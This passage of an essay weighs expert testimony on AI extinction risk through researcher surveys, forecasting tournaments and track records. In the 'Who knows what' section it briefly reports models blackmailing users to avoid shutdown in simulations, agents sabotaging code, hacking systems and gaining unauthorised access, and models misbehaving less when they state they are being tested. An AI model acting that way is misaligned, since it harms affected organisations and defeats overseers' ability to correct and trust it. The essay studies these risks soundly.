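Ballantyne advises people who find themselves trespassing to acquire the missing expertise or to answer a narrower question. They can also make conditional claims, such as "if governments do not intervene, this will happen", and let someone else judge whether the condition will hold.

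### Who knows what

The argument for extinction through loss of control has at least five parts. AI models must have dangerous tendencies, training must fail to remove them, and capabilities must grow far beyond today's. Companies and governments must then fail to contain the danger, and the loss of control must kill everyone.

Researchers have the most evidence about how models behave. In 2025 Anthropic published simulated scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down, though it had seen no such behaviour in real use at the time. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) described four more kinds of misbehaviour by AI agents, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. By then some of the evidence came from outside simulations. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised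 access to other organisations' systems. It found three by searching about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests. The search missed some records, and the fourth incident, from January, came to light only in August.

Other tests were more reassuring. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, by Souly, Kirk and colleagues at the British government's AI Security Institute, examined whether four leading models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants. It confirmed no case of sabotage. But a good result is hard to interpret if a model can tell that it is being tested. In Anthropic's 2025 experiments, a model misbehaved less when it stated that it was in a test than when it stated that the situation was real. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for one of its recent models, warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is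 reliable everywhere.

Safety researchers know more than anyone else about this part of the argument, and other specialists can check much of their work. Their results are good evidence that current models sometimes deceive people and break rules. They do not settle whether a far more capable model would have lasting goals of its own, or whether better engineering would solve the problem, as LeCun thinks.

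Safety researchers are also the people to ask whether training can remove dangerous tendencies, since they invent and test the methods. They can measure whether a method makes a current model lie less often, but not yet whether it would work on a system that understands the method better than they do. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers have discussed supervising smarter-than-human models mostly in theory.

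It would help to know how well safety researchers can tell promising work from unpromising work. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) collected some evidence on this in August for *TASTE*, which tested whether AI models could judge safety research. They recruited ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience to score 135 research proposals written by Claude. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed it in pairs and revised their scores.

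Before the discussions, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53 per cent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Discussion did not raise the overall figure. Agreement reached 68 per cent only when a researcher was strongly confident after the discussion. Baig and colleagues selected 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other, on a scale of 1 to 5. They estimated that other researchers would prefer the same proposal 77 per cent of the time. The best AI model matched the confident researcher's choice 60 per cent of the time.

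So the 77 per cent figure comes from fairly clear cases, and it measures agreement rather than accuracy, since nobody knows which proposals would have led to useful research. The test was also hard, because the researchers had only about ten minutes for each proposal and Claude had already filtered out weaker ones. Still, when Baig and colleagues analysed recordings of the discussions, they traced 23 per cent of the disagreements to different expectations about things like how well a technique would generalise or how future AIs would behave. Forecasts of extinction depend on such expectations. Kahneman and Klein's conditions help to explain why these expectations differ, because a safety researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea was any good.

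AI researchers at the leading companies are the best informed about the growth of capabilities, since they see models before the public does. Safety researchers at those companies share some of this advantage, but those elsewhere mostly do not. Even specialists in measuring AI can be badly wrong. In 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation launched ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that people could solve but on which every leading AI model scored below 1 per cent. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* recalls that the designers expected even an AI that solved the games to need more moves than a person. Later that year Astra scored 99.9 per cent, using software that preserved its reasoning between moves. According to R&D World, it used fewer moves than the median human on 96 per cent of the levels it completed.

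The designers at least found out quickly that they were wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that people can forecast such milestones and get better at it, but they caution that people may learn little from a benchmark score about what AI will do in the wider world.

Historians, political scientists, economists and people who have run regulatory agencies have the most relevant expertise on how companies and governments would respond. They can study past cases, though these support different conclusions. Yampolskiy cites tobacco companies, which assured the public for years that cigarettes were safe. Someone more hopeful could cite aviation, where manufacturers and regulators made a dangerous technology very safe, but they did so by learning from crashes, and nobody would be left to learn from an extinction. Safety researchers in AI companies can give valuable testimony about how their employers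 treat internal warnings, but that doesn't make them authorities on what the American and Chinese governments would do in a crisis.

The evidence is thinnest on whether a loss of control would kill everyone. An epidemiologist can estimate whether an engineered disease would reach remote islands, and an agronomist can estimate how many people would survive the collapse of world trade. Neither knows what goals a superintelligent machine would have or what weapons it could invent. Safety researchers have probably thought about this longer than anyone. But the argument about subgoals shows only that such a machine would have a reason to disable the people in its way, so Gary Marcus is right to ask for a further argument that it would kill everyone.

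A simple calculation shows how much these last three parts matter. Suppose two people both accept an 80 per cent chance that advanced models will have dangerous tendencies and, if they do, an 80 per cent chance that training will fail to remove them. For each of the three remaining parts, one person says 80 per cent and the other says 20, assuming that the earlier parts have come true. The first person's estimate of the chance of extinction by this route is about 33 per cent (0.8⁵), and the second's is about 0.5 per cent (0.8² × 0.2³). Their estimates differ by a factor of 64, even though they agree on the questions that safety researchers know most about. The figures are invented, and a full estimate would include other routes, such as someone deliberately building an AI to kill people.

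## How many experts are worried, and what is their agreement worth?

If each expert's estimate of extinction risk is mostly intuition, averaging many estimates might help. A crowd's average guess at the number of sweets in a jar is usually better than most of the individual guesses, because the high guesses and the low guesses balance out. Surveys of AI experts could work the same way, provided the respondents are typical of AI experts and don't all make the same mistake.

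### What AI researchers say

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016, most recently in 2024, and published the latest results in September 2026. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, reports that the 1,580 respondents had presented papers at major AI conferences and that most worked at universities, not companies. More than half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. Seventy-two per cent wanted safety research given higher priority. They answered two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Alexander thinks the figures would probably be higher now.

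The surveys' probability covers disempowerment as well as extinction, so it would include a future in which machines run everything and people survive without any say in it. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, accepts in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about its methods that nobody knows how much of that probability is for literal extinction, and mentions some evidence that the share is low.

Much more detail is available about the 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. They wrote to roughly 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part, a response rate of 15 per cent. Nearly everyone answered a question about the long-run effects of machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents divided 100 per cent probability among five outcomes, from extremely good to extremely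 bad. They had to assume that such machines would one day exist, so anyone who doubted this would put the overall risk lower than their answer here. AI Impacts also asked each person one of three questions about extinction, assigned at random to find out how much the wording mattered.

| What the 2023 question was about | Answers | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" long-run effects, with human extinction as the example | 2,704 | 5% | 38% |
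| Future AI advances causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 41% |
| The same outcome because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 51% |

Extinction through loss of control cannot be more likely than extinction from AI by any route, because it is one of those routes. Yet the people who were asked the narrower question gave a higher median, 10 per cent rather than 5. The gap looks bigger than it is because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can move from one round number to the next when only a few people in a hundred change their answers.

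The 2024 results could mislead readers in the same way. If over half of the respondents gave at least 10 per cent, the median must have been at least 10 per cent, and a newspaper could truthfully report that AI researchers' estimate of the danger had doubled in a year. But the share of respondents giving at least 10 per cent may have risen only from 47 per cent to a little over 50.

Sixty-eight per cent of the 2023 respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5 per cent. Earlier surveys that Grace and colleagues reviewed also found concern. In a 2019 survey, 524 machine-learning researchers gave extremely bad outcomes a median probability of 2 per cent. In a 2022 survey, 36 per cent of 327 researchers in computational linguistics agreed that decisions made by AI could plausibly cause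 a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

### What worries them most

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey whose results sound quite different. In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. The team asked "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for a probability. Only 3.4 per cent of the 3,718 people who wrote an answer named existential risk. More people mentioned malicious use (10.6 per cent), other misuse (9.9), misinformation (8.8) or jobs (7.1).

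O'Donovan and colleagues present this as a corrective to the focus on long-term, speculative risks in AI safety. They also criticise AI Impacts for treating AI researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and for asking them to reduce their views to a probability. They say that doing so hides uncertainty and leaves no room for other concerns.

The two sets of results are compatible. A researcher might put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent and still worry more about misinformation, which is already here. Many homeowners would similarly say they worry more about the mortgage than about a fire, but most of them pay for fire insurance. When Grace and colleagues asked how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, the spread of false information also came top, with 86 per cent saying "substantial" or "extreme".

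The 3.4 per cent also leaves out some closely related fears. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers into categories, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the figure "doesn't tell the full story" because a larger group worried about controlling or aligning advanced AI. That category held another 4 per cent of answers, so the two together account for at most 7.4 per cent. Extinction is therefore not the main worry of most AI researchers, but the UCL survey doesn't show how likely they think it is.

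### Would they slow it down?

In 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers what speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five per cent chose slower progress, 39 per cent chose faster, and the rest chose the current speed. In the UCL survey a year later, about half of the respondents thought artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can match humans at most tasks) was inevitable. According to Tech Brew (2025), they were more likely than the others to favour fast development.

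Opinion may have shifted since. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. By the time his article appeared in November, the heads of several leading companies had also called for a slower pace, which must have made that view easier to hold. But a person could want the frontier companies to slow down and still hope for faster progress in medical AI, for example, so the gap between 35 per cent and "more than half" does not measure how many people changed their minds.

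### The people who did not answer

About 85 per cent of the researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part in its survey. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would exaggerate how worried the whole group was. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complains that the survey may have been biased towards alarm.

In theory, the bias from non-response could be enormous. If everyone who ignored the invitation would have put the risk below 10 per cent, only about 7 per cent of the researchers contacted would put it at 10 per cent or more (47 per cent of the 15 per cent who responded). If everyone who ignored it would have said 10 per cent or more, the figure would be 92 per cent. Both cases are absurd, but we can't tell from the response rate alone where between them the true figure lies.

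AI Impacts has several replies. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid participants about $50, which should have attracted some people without strong feelings about the subject. Of those who answered any questions, 95 per cent finished the survey, so few sceptics can have quit when they reached the questions about extinction. Women did respond less often, at about two-thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who had taken their first degree in Asia also responded less often, but they gave higher estimates of the risk, so correcting that imbalance might have raised the survey's overall estimate.

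AI Impacts has the most persuasive reply to the concern that campaigners inflated the results. It looked only at respondents who had given "a little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was 5 per cent, the same as everyone else's. If campaigners had inflated the results, leaving them out should have lowered the median.

This is good evidence that committed campaigners did not produce the 5 per cent figure, but it also makes the figure less useful. AI Impacts defined "a little" thought as the subject having come up in conversation a few times, and "very little" as perhaps not remembering having thought about it at all. People like this are experts in machine learning, but a 5 per cent estimate from them is little more than a first impression. Field's survey suggests that they are not unusual, since most of the AI researchers in it barely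 knew some of the basic ideas of AI safety.

Anyone who rejects AI Impacts' results because too few people responded should be at least as wary of the UCL survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the questionnaire. They analysed responses from about 4 per cent of the people they invited, and they did not pay participants. AI Impacts' 2024 survey probably had a lower response rate than its 2023 survey, since Grace mentions tens of thousands of people who did not take part. AI Impacts gave them a link to explain why, and of the twelve who used it, two said they wanted to prevent consequences they expected from this kind of research.

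### How the wording changes the answer

Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ezra Karger and others as an extreme example of how wording can affect estimates. The researchers asked college graduates, who were not AI experts, to estimate the existential risk from AI. When people answered with a percentage, the median was about 5 per cent. Others first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their median was about 1 in 15 million, or 750,000 times lower.

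Both formats probably influenced people's answers. Someone who answers in percentages will usually pick a whole number, and the smallest one above zero is 1 per cent. Someone who has just read about lightning may assume that the answer should be of a similar size. Most of these people probably had no settled belief about the number until someone asked for one, so we can't conclude that either the lower or the higher number is what the public really believes.

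AI Impacts doubts that its respondents wrote "5 per cent" when they meant one in a million. A person who meant one in a million would more naturally enter 0 or 1. Many respondents entered 10 or even 50 per cent, which are hard to explain as attempts to write a tiny number. If learning to think about small probabilities lowered people's estimates, those who had thought most about advanced AI should have given the lowest figures, but they gave similar or somewhat higher ones. Grace also points out that, as far as she knows, the dramatic result has been found only once.

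These are reasonable answers, and AI researchers may well be less suggestible about probabilities than the public. But AI Impacts found that wording had a large effect on its own respondents when it asked about dates. Some named the year by which they thought there was a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans, while others gave the probability that this would happen by certain fixed years. The 50 per cent point was 17 years away with the first method and 34 years away with the second. Combining both methods gave a date of 2047. Yet when AI Impacts asked when machines would be able to take over every *occupation*, the date was 2116, 69 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so the two dates should be about the same.

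With effects as large as these, it would be unwise to base a policy on the difference between a median of 2 per cent in one survey and 10 per cent in another. The surveys are stronger evidence that many AI researchers take the danger seriously, since this holds whichever version of the question they read.

### Why safety researchers are more worried

Surveys of AI researchers include few people who work on safety. In February 2026, the organisers of a meeting for leaders in AI safety and existential risk ran a much smaller survey of people due to attend. They asked for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100, from any cause. Among the 59 who let the organisers publish their answers, the median was 25 per cent and the mean 34 per cent, with answers from 5 to 95 per cent. One of them put extinction itself below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance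 of permanent disempowerment.

Safety researchers may give higher figures than AI researchers because they have learned more about the danger. They may also have chosen the field because they were already worried. Imagine that 1,000 computer scientists read the argument about subgoals for the first time. Most put the risk at 1 or 2 per cent, but 50 put it at 25 per cent or more, and those 50 leave their jobs to work on safety. Ten years later, the median estimate in a survey of these safety researchers would be at least 25 per cent, even if none of them had learned anything since.

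AI researchers are also a self-selected group. People who expect great benefits from advanced AI are more likely to spend a career building it than people who think building it is a terrible mistake. In the UCL survey, 87 per cent of researchers thought the benefits of AI outweighed or balanced its risks. The average AI researcher is therefore no more neutral than the average safety researcher.

Hinton and Bengio are harder to explain in this way, since they spent decades developing neural networks before they began to warn about them. Alexander emphasizes this, and it fairly answers the claim that only people who were afraid from the start are worried now. Still, two famous converts don't show how most people's views change when they study the question. Someone who joins a safety team, becomes less worried and returns to ordinary engineering will not appear in a survey of safety leaders.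 Researchers could learn more by asking the same newcomers to estimate the risk every year, including those who leave the field.

### When five opinions count as one

Suppose a legislator is 10 per cent confident that the danger is real enough to deserve serious attention, and a researcher tells her that it is. How much this should change her confidence depends on how much more likely the researcher would be to say so if it were true than if it were false. If the researcher would be three times as likely to say so, she should multiply her odds by three. Her 10 per cent confidence is equivalent to odds of 1 to 9, so her new odds are 3 to 9, or 25 per cent.

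If five researchers tell her the same thing, each having reached that view independently, she multiplies her odds by three for each of them. The odds become 243 to 9, or 27 to 1, and her confidence rises to about 96 per cent. Independence here means that, if she already knew whether the danger was real, hearing one researcher's opinion would not help her predict the others'.

But if four of the five are only repeating the first, like the junior surgeons who echo their head of department, she should stay at 25 per cent. If the five have two independent lines of evidence between them, she should be 50 per cent confident, and if they have three, 75 per cent.

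She would be misusing this calculation if she applied it to the probabilities themselves. Five researchers who each put the chance of extinction at 10 per cent do not give her grounds to believe it is 96 per cent. If they all reached that figure from the same evidence, their combined estimate is still 10 per cent.

Selection weakens the evidence from expert agreement even when experts form their views independently. Suppose a safety researcher would have a 95 per cent chance of calling the danger real if it were, and a 90 per cent chance if it were not, because people who doubt it seldom enter the field. Each report would multiply the odds by only about 1.06, so five independent reports would raise the legislator's confidence from 10 per cent to about 13. A single researcher who told her the danger was not real would affect her more, lowering her confidence from 10 per cent to about 5, because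 that answer would be twice as likely if there were no danger (10 per cent against 5).

Shared errors also limit how much averaging more estimates improves accuracy. If there are n people and the correlation between any two people's errors is r, their average is only as accurate as the average of n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent people. With a correlation of 0.1, the average of the 1,580 researchers in the 2024 survey would be as accurate as that of about ten independent ones, and AI Impacts could not get beyond ten by recruiting more. With a correlation of 0.5, the 59 safety leaders would be equivalent to about two independent people. Nobody has measured these correlations, but they would not have to be very high to make the size of a survey almost irrelevant.

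### How independent are the experts?

The news does not seem to drive AI researchers' survey answers. AI Impacts surveyed them in the summer of 2022 and again in October 2023. Between the two surveys, OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Hinton and the heads of three leading companies signed the Center for AI Safety's statement about extinction. If respondents had been repeating what famous people said, their estimates should have gone up, but the share who gave at least a 10 per cent chance to extremely bad outcomes fell from 48 to 38 per cent, and the mean estimate fell from 14 to 9 per cent. AI Impacts had also widened the survey from two venues to six, but this probably does not explain the fall, because researchers from the original two held much the same views as the rest.

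A private survey is better evidence of independent agreement than an open letter. People deciding whether to sign *Pacing the Frontier* could see which of their colleagues and bosses already had, so its 1,386 names may represent far fewer separate judgements. The survey of safety leaders has a similar problem, because some of them had already read memos that other people at the meeting had written about which risks mattered most.

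*Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the safety research organisation FAR AI, offers evidence about how safety researchers think. It is a set of interviews with 17 experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked them to reason from their own understanding rather than defer to others, and found the field more divided than an outsider might suppose.

In the usual story of catastrophe, a capable system with the wrong goals seizes control. Seven of the 17 interviewees accepted this story to some degree, and two explicitly disagreed. Not all of the others took a position, because the interviewer did not raise every topic with everyone. Some were more concerned about extreme inequality, the collapse of institutions or a gradual loss of human influence. Seven expected the first human-level AI to be broadly similar to the language models of the time, and four expected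 something quite different. Several talked about mistakes the field had made, and common complaints included that it was too insular and lacked independent thought.

The interviewer sought people with varied opinions, so the sample may exaggerate the disagreement. It may also miss some disagreement. Nobody took part from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an influential safety organisation that many interviewees criticised, and everyone the interviewer approached already accepted, at least to some extent, that AI was an existential risk.

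People in the field disagree about how the catastrophe would happen, which is encouraging because they would disagree less if they were merely copying a leader. If they had found several separate routes to disaster, their agreement that AI is dangerous would be worth more than if they all relied on one argument. But they could also disagree because people who are sure of a conclusion can keep believing it while their reasons change. If an interviewee stopped believing in a sudden takeover and became equally worried about gradual disempowerment, an outsider could not easily tell whether new evidence had persuaded them or they had only found another argument for the same fear.

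The legislator in the example should therefore treat five safety researchers from the same circle as about two independent witnesses, which would make her about 50 per cent confident that the danger is real. That estimate is a guess, and it assumes that each independent report makes the claim three times as likely. This may be too high if people join the field because they already believe the claim. She would learn more from a sixth witness who had come to the question another way than from ten more people who had learned the argument from the same colleagues. The sixth witness could be a historian of arms races, or an AI researcher who had set out to refute the argument and failed.

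## How good is their record of prediction?

The legislator could also ask how often her witnesses have been right before. Goldman thought a track record might be a novice's best evidence about an expert. Nobody can score a forecast of human extinction, but people who make such forecasts usually predict nearer events too, and several groups have compared those predictions with what happened.

### The 2022 tournament

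The most ambitious of these efforts is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, shortly before OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Its 169 participants included 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease or existential risk in general. They estimated the chance that various dangers would wipe out humanity by 2100, and also answered questions about the next few years.

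Participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then joined separate online groups, where they could change their answers after a discussion. Later stages mixed the two so that they could try to persuade each other. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which uses the results to estimate the danger from future biotechnology.

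The organisers could not wait until 2100 to reward accuracy on the long-term questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) had already noted that feedback on such questions comes slowly and that it is hard to find nearer events to stand in for the distant ones. They instead rewarded people for predicting what other participants would say. The hope is that careful people will expect other careful people to get close to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that this method has worked as well as ordinary scoring in some settings, such as predicting the effects of Covid-19 policies. But they suspect that where evidence is scarce, the easiest way to predict other people's answers is to start from the last published median.

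The AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. The superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent, about an eighth of that. Opinions also varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts said 12 per cent or more, while another quarter said 0.25 per cent or less, below the superforecasters' median.

Few participants changed their minds after months of argument. Some blamed the format in their replies to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One recalled a team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, where feedback often took more than a week. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and did so more freely when later events were unlikely to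 embarrass them. The participants most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

People who gave high estimates of the risk from AI tended to give high estimates for engineered diseases and nuclear weapons too. Some of the disagreement may therefore have been about how easily anything could destroy humanity, and knowing about neural networks is little help in judging that.

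The two groups differed in more than expertise. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who were willing to spend dozens of hours debating human extinction with strangers may not be typical of experts.

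### The first 38 answers

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A year earlier, Narayanan and Kapoor had advised anyone who gave any weight to the extinction estimates to prefer the superforecasters', because past research had found that domain experts were worse at forecasting. These scores do not support that ranking.

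Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, who scored about as well as someone near the bottom 3 per cent of participants. But individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, which were to predict that nothing would change and to predict that the current trend would continue. Many questions suited these rules because they concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule that the current trend would continue.

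AI progress surprised everyone. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened.

| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
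| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups considered these outcomes unlikely, but the superforecasters were further off. The four results are far from independent, since rapid improvement in language models would raise all of them. If the legislator had trusted the two groups equally on the speed of AI progress and treats the results as a single surprise, she should now favour the experts by about 2.5 to 1. If the results were independent, she could multiply the ratios between the experts' and superforecasters' probabilities and favour the experts by about 65 to 1.

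Superforecasters were more accurate than experts on the questions about climate technology, however. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 0.32 million and the experts' was 0.60 million. Experts may expect more from new technology in general than superforecasters do. That would explain why they did better on AI and worse on carbon capture, even if they had no special insight into either.

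The institute had hoped to learn whether accurate forecasters held particular views on long-term risks, but the correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of the various risks were all close to zero. This is not very surprising, because the participants who were most and least concerned about AI had largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators, so the short-term results could do little to show which group was right about the long term.

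The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts 9 per cent.

### Forecasts that events overtook

More recent predictions about AI have mostly been too cautious as well. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd concluded that when company leaders expected something in six months, a reader who allowed six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

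Todd's record was among the better ones, but it contains some large errors. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of extremely difficult mathematics problems, and that it would score 97 per cent in 2030. It reached 94 per cent by September 2026. He also gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving a problem as hard as the Millennium Problems, a set of mathematical questions with large cash prizes, by the end of 2027. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, and that by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

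The median respondent to AI Impacts' 2024 survey expected AI to solve a problem of that kind in about 2054. An error of almost three decades about mathematics is a reason to distrust these researchers' sense of timing, but not to think they exaggerated the risk of extinction, because they expected AI to become capable much later than it did.

*AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress written by forecasters who worry about where such progress leads, has held up better than most predictions. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as the scenario. It was too slow in one respect, since it had the largest AI company earning at an annual rate of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion. This is a success for people who had been accused of exaggerating. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google,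 was one of the few people to foresee AI's advance in mathematics. Marcus, a critic of the AI companies, called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

Some forecasts were accurate rather than too slow. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that in one survey, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40 per cent, and the result was 40.7. The respondents were also about right on a test of AI research skills and fairly close on two others, though they underestimated progress on a cybersecurity test by 20 percentage points. How accurate forecasters look depends partly on which ones are assessed. Todd, who was more optimistic than most of his own panel, expected a lower FrontierMath score than this group did, even though his forecast was for a year later.

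Most forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have large effects on economic growth or employment. This matters because extinction risk depends on AI's effects in the world as well as its performance on tests, and forecasters can predict test results accurately while being quite wrong about those effects.

*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) calls AI a "forecasting anomaly". AI programs now match or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet both underestimate AI progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at only 5 per cent. Some experts Alexander spoke to disagree that there is an anomaly. But if skill at forecasting elections does not carry over even to next year's AI models, there is little reason to expect it to carry over to extinction.

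Forecasters have begun to revise their AI timelines. The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a regular panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), published in June, reports the panel's forecasts from April and May. Under the institute's strict definition, artificial general intelligence is an AI system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100 and, assuming they did, expected it in 2050. The median superforecaster said 2047.

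The superforecasters had therefore come to expect AI progress slightly sooner than the experts did. They had also raised their estimates of how much AI would change society by 2040. On a ten-point scale that puts electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9, their average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 in nine months. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06, so the gap between the two groups shrank by about half.

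AI nearly reached one of the panel's forecasts for the end of 2026 before the survey had even closed. The experts were asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent success by then, measured by the time a human expert would need. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record was 1.5 hours, and the experts' median prediction for December was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model.

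### Eliezer Yudkowsky's record

Averages can hide individuals who are much better or worse than their colleagues, and people rarely defer to an average. Many of those who worry about AI defer instead to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and has probably thought about AI risk for longer than anyone else. By 2022 he was writing that AI was virtually certain to kill everyone. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argued that Yudkowsky's estimates deserve no more weight than those of any other intelligent person who has studied the subject at length. Garfinkel still took the danger seriously, and put the chance of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

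Garfinkel's clearest examples of failed predictions are old. In 1999, Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected nanotechnology capable of destroying the planet to arrive by 2010. In 2001, he thought his own small team could build an AI that surpassed humans, probably by 2008 or 2010.

A third example comes from Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. Yudkowsky imagined a small team in a basement having a few deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite its own code and would then transform the world very quickly. Hanson thought Yudkowsky was underrating computing power and data, and so far Hanson has been right. But Hanson also praised Cyc, a project to build up an AI's knowledge by hand, which Garfinkel describes as a clear dead end.

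Garfinkel wrote in 2022 that many people in the field had moved away from the idea of a sudden takeoff. Four years later, staff at the frontier companies were warning that AI might soon automate AI research. Yudkowsky was badly wrong about who would build the machine, since these companies are nothing like a team in a basement and need enormous amounts of computing power. But his idea that AI would speed up its own development no longer looks eccentric, and someone compiling the list today might judge this example less harshly.

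Garfinkel acknowledged that he had cherry-picked the examples and that a full survey would make Yudkowsky look better. He thought this was fair because Yudkowsky often draws attention to his own successes. The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that the method was unsound. In a new field, he wrote, "a mixed track record is the price of entry", and most people with cleaner records have never made a bold claim. Ngo agreed that Yudkowsky is overconfident, but proposed correcting for this and still giving the underlying worldview a good deal of weight, because he thought deference was mainly useful for deciding which ideas to take seriously.

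Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected that this might suit researchers but not people who have to make decisions. Suppose a funder is deciding whether to support work against pandemics that could end humanity. If AI is 99.99 per cent certain to kill everyone anyway, that work matters in only one future out of 10,000. If the chance is 50 per cent, it matters in half of them. The work is 5,000 times as valuable in the second case, so the funder cannot just agree that Yudkowsky is interesting and ignore his estimate.

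In later reflections on the discussion, Garfinkel conceded that he had not done enough to weigh Yudkowsky's long study of the subject against his mistakes, which left the main conclusion poorly supported. In hindsight, he would also have explained how he chose the examples, and might have dropped one about a technical argument that he had perhaps read uncharitably. But he stood by the claim that Yudkowsky tends towards dramatic and overconfident predictions. He did not see the nanotechnology forecast as an ordinary youthful mistake, because it so closely resembles Yudkowsky's current forecast that an emerging technology will soon kill everyone.

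He also denied that pioneers are especially good judges of their own ideas. The first person to take the Covid-19 lab leak theory seriously is not necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. Pioneers may be attached to their theory, and some adopt it early because they need less evidence than other people.

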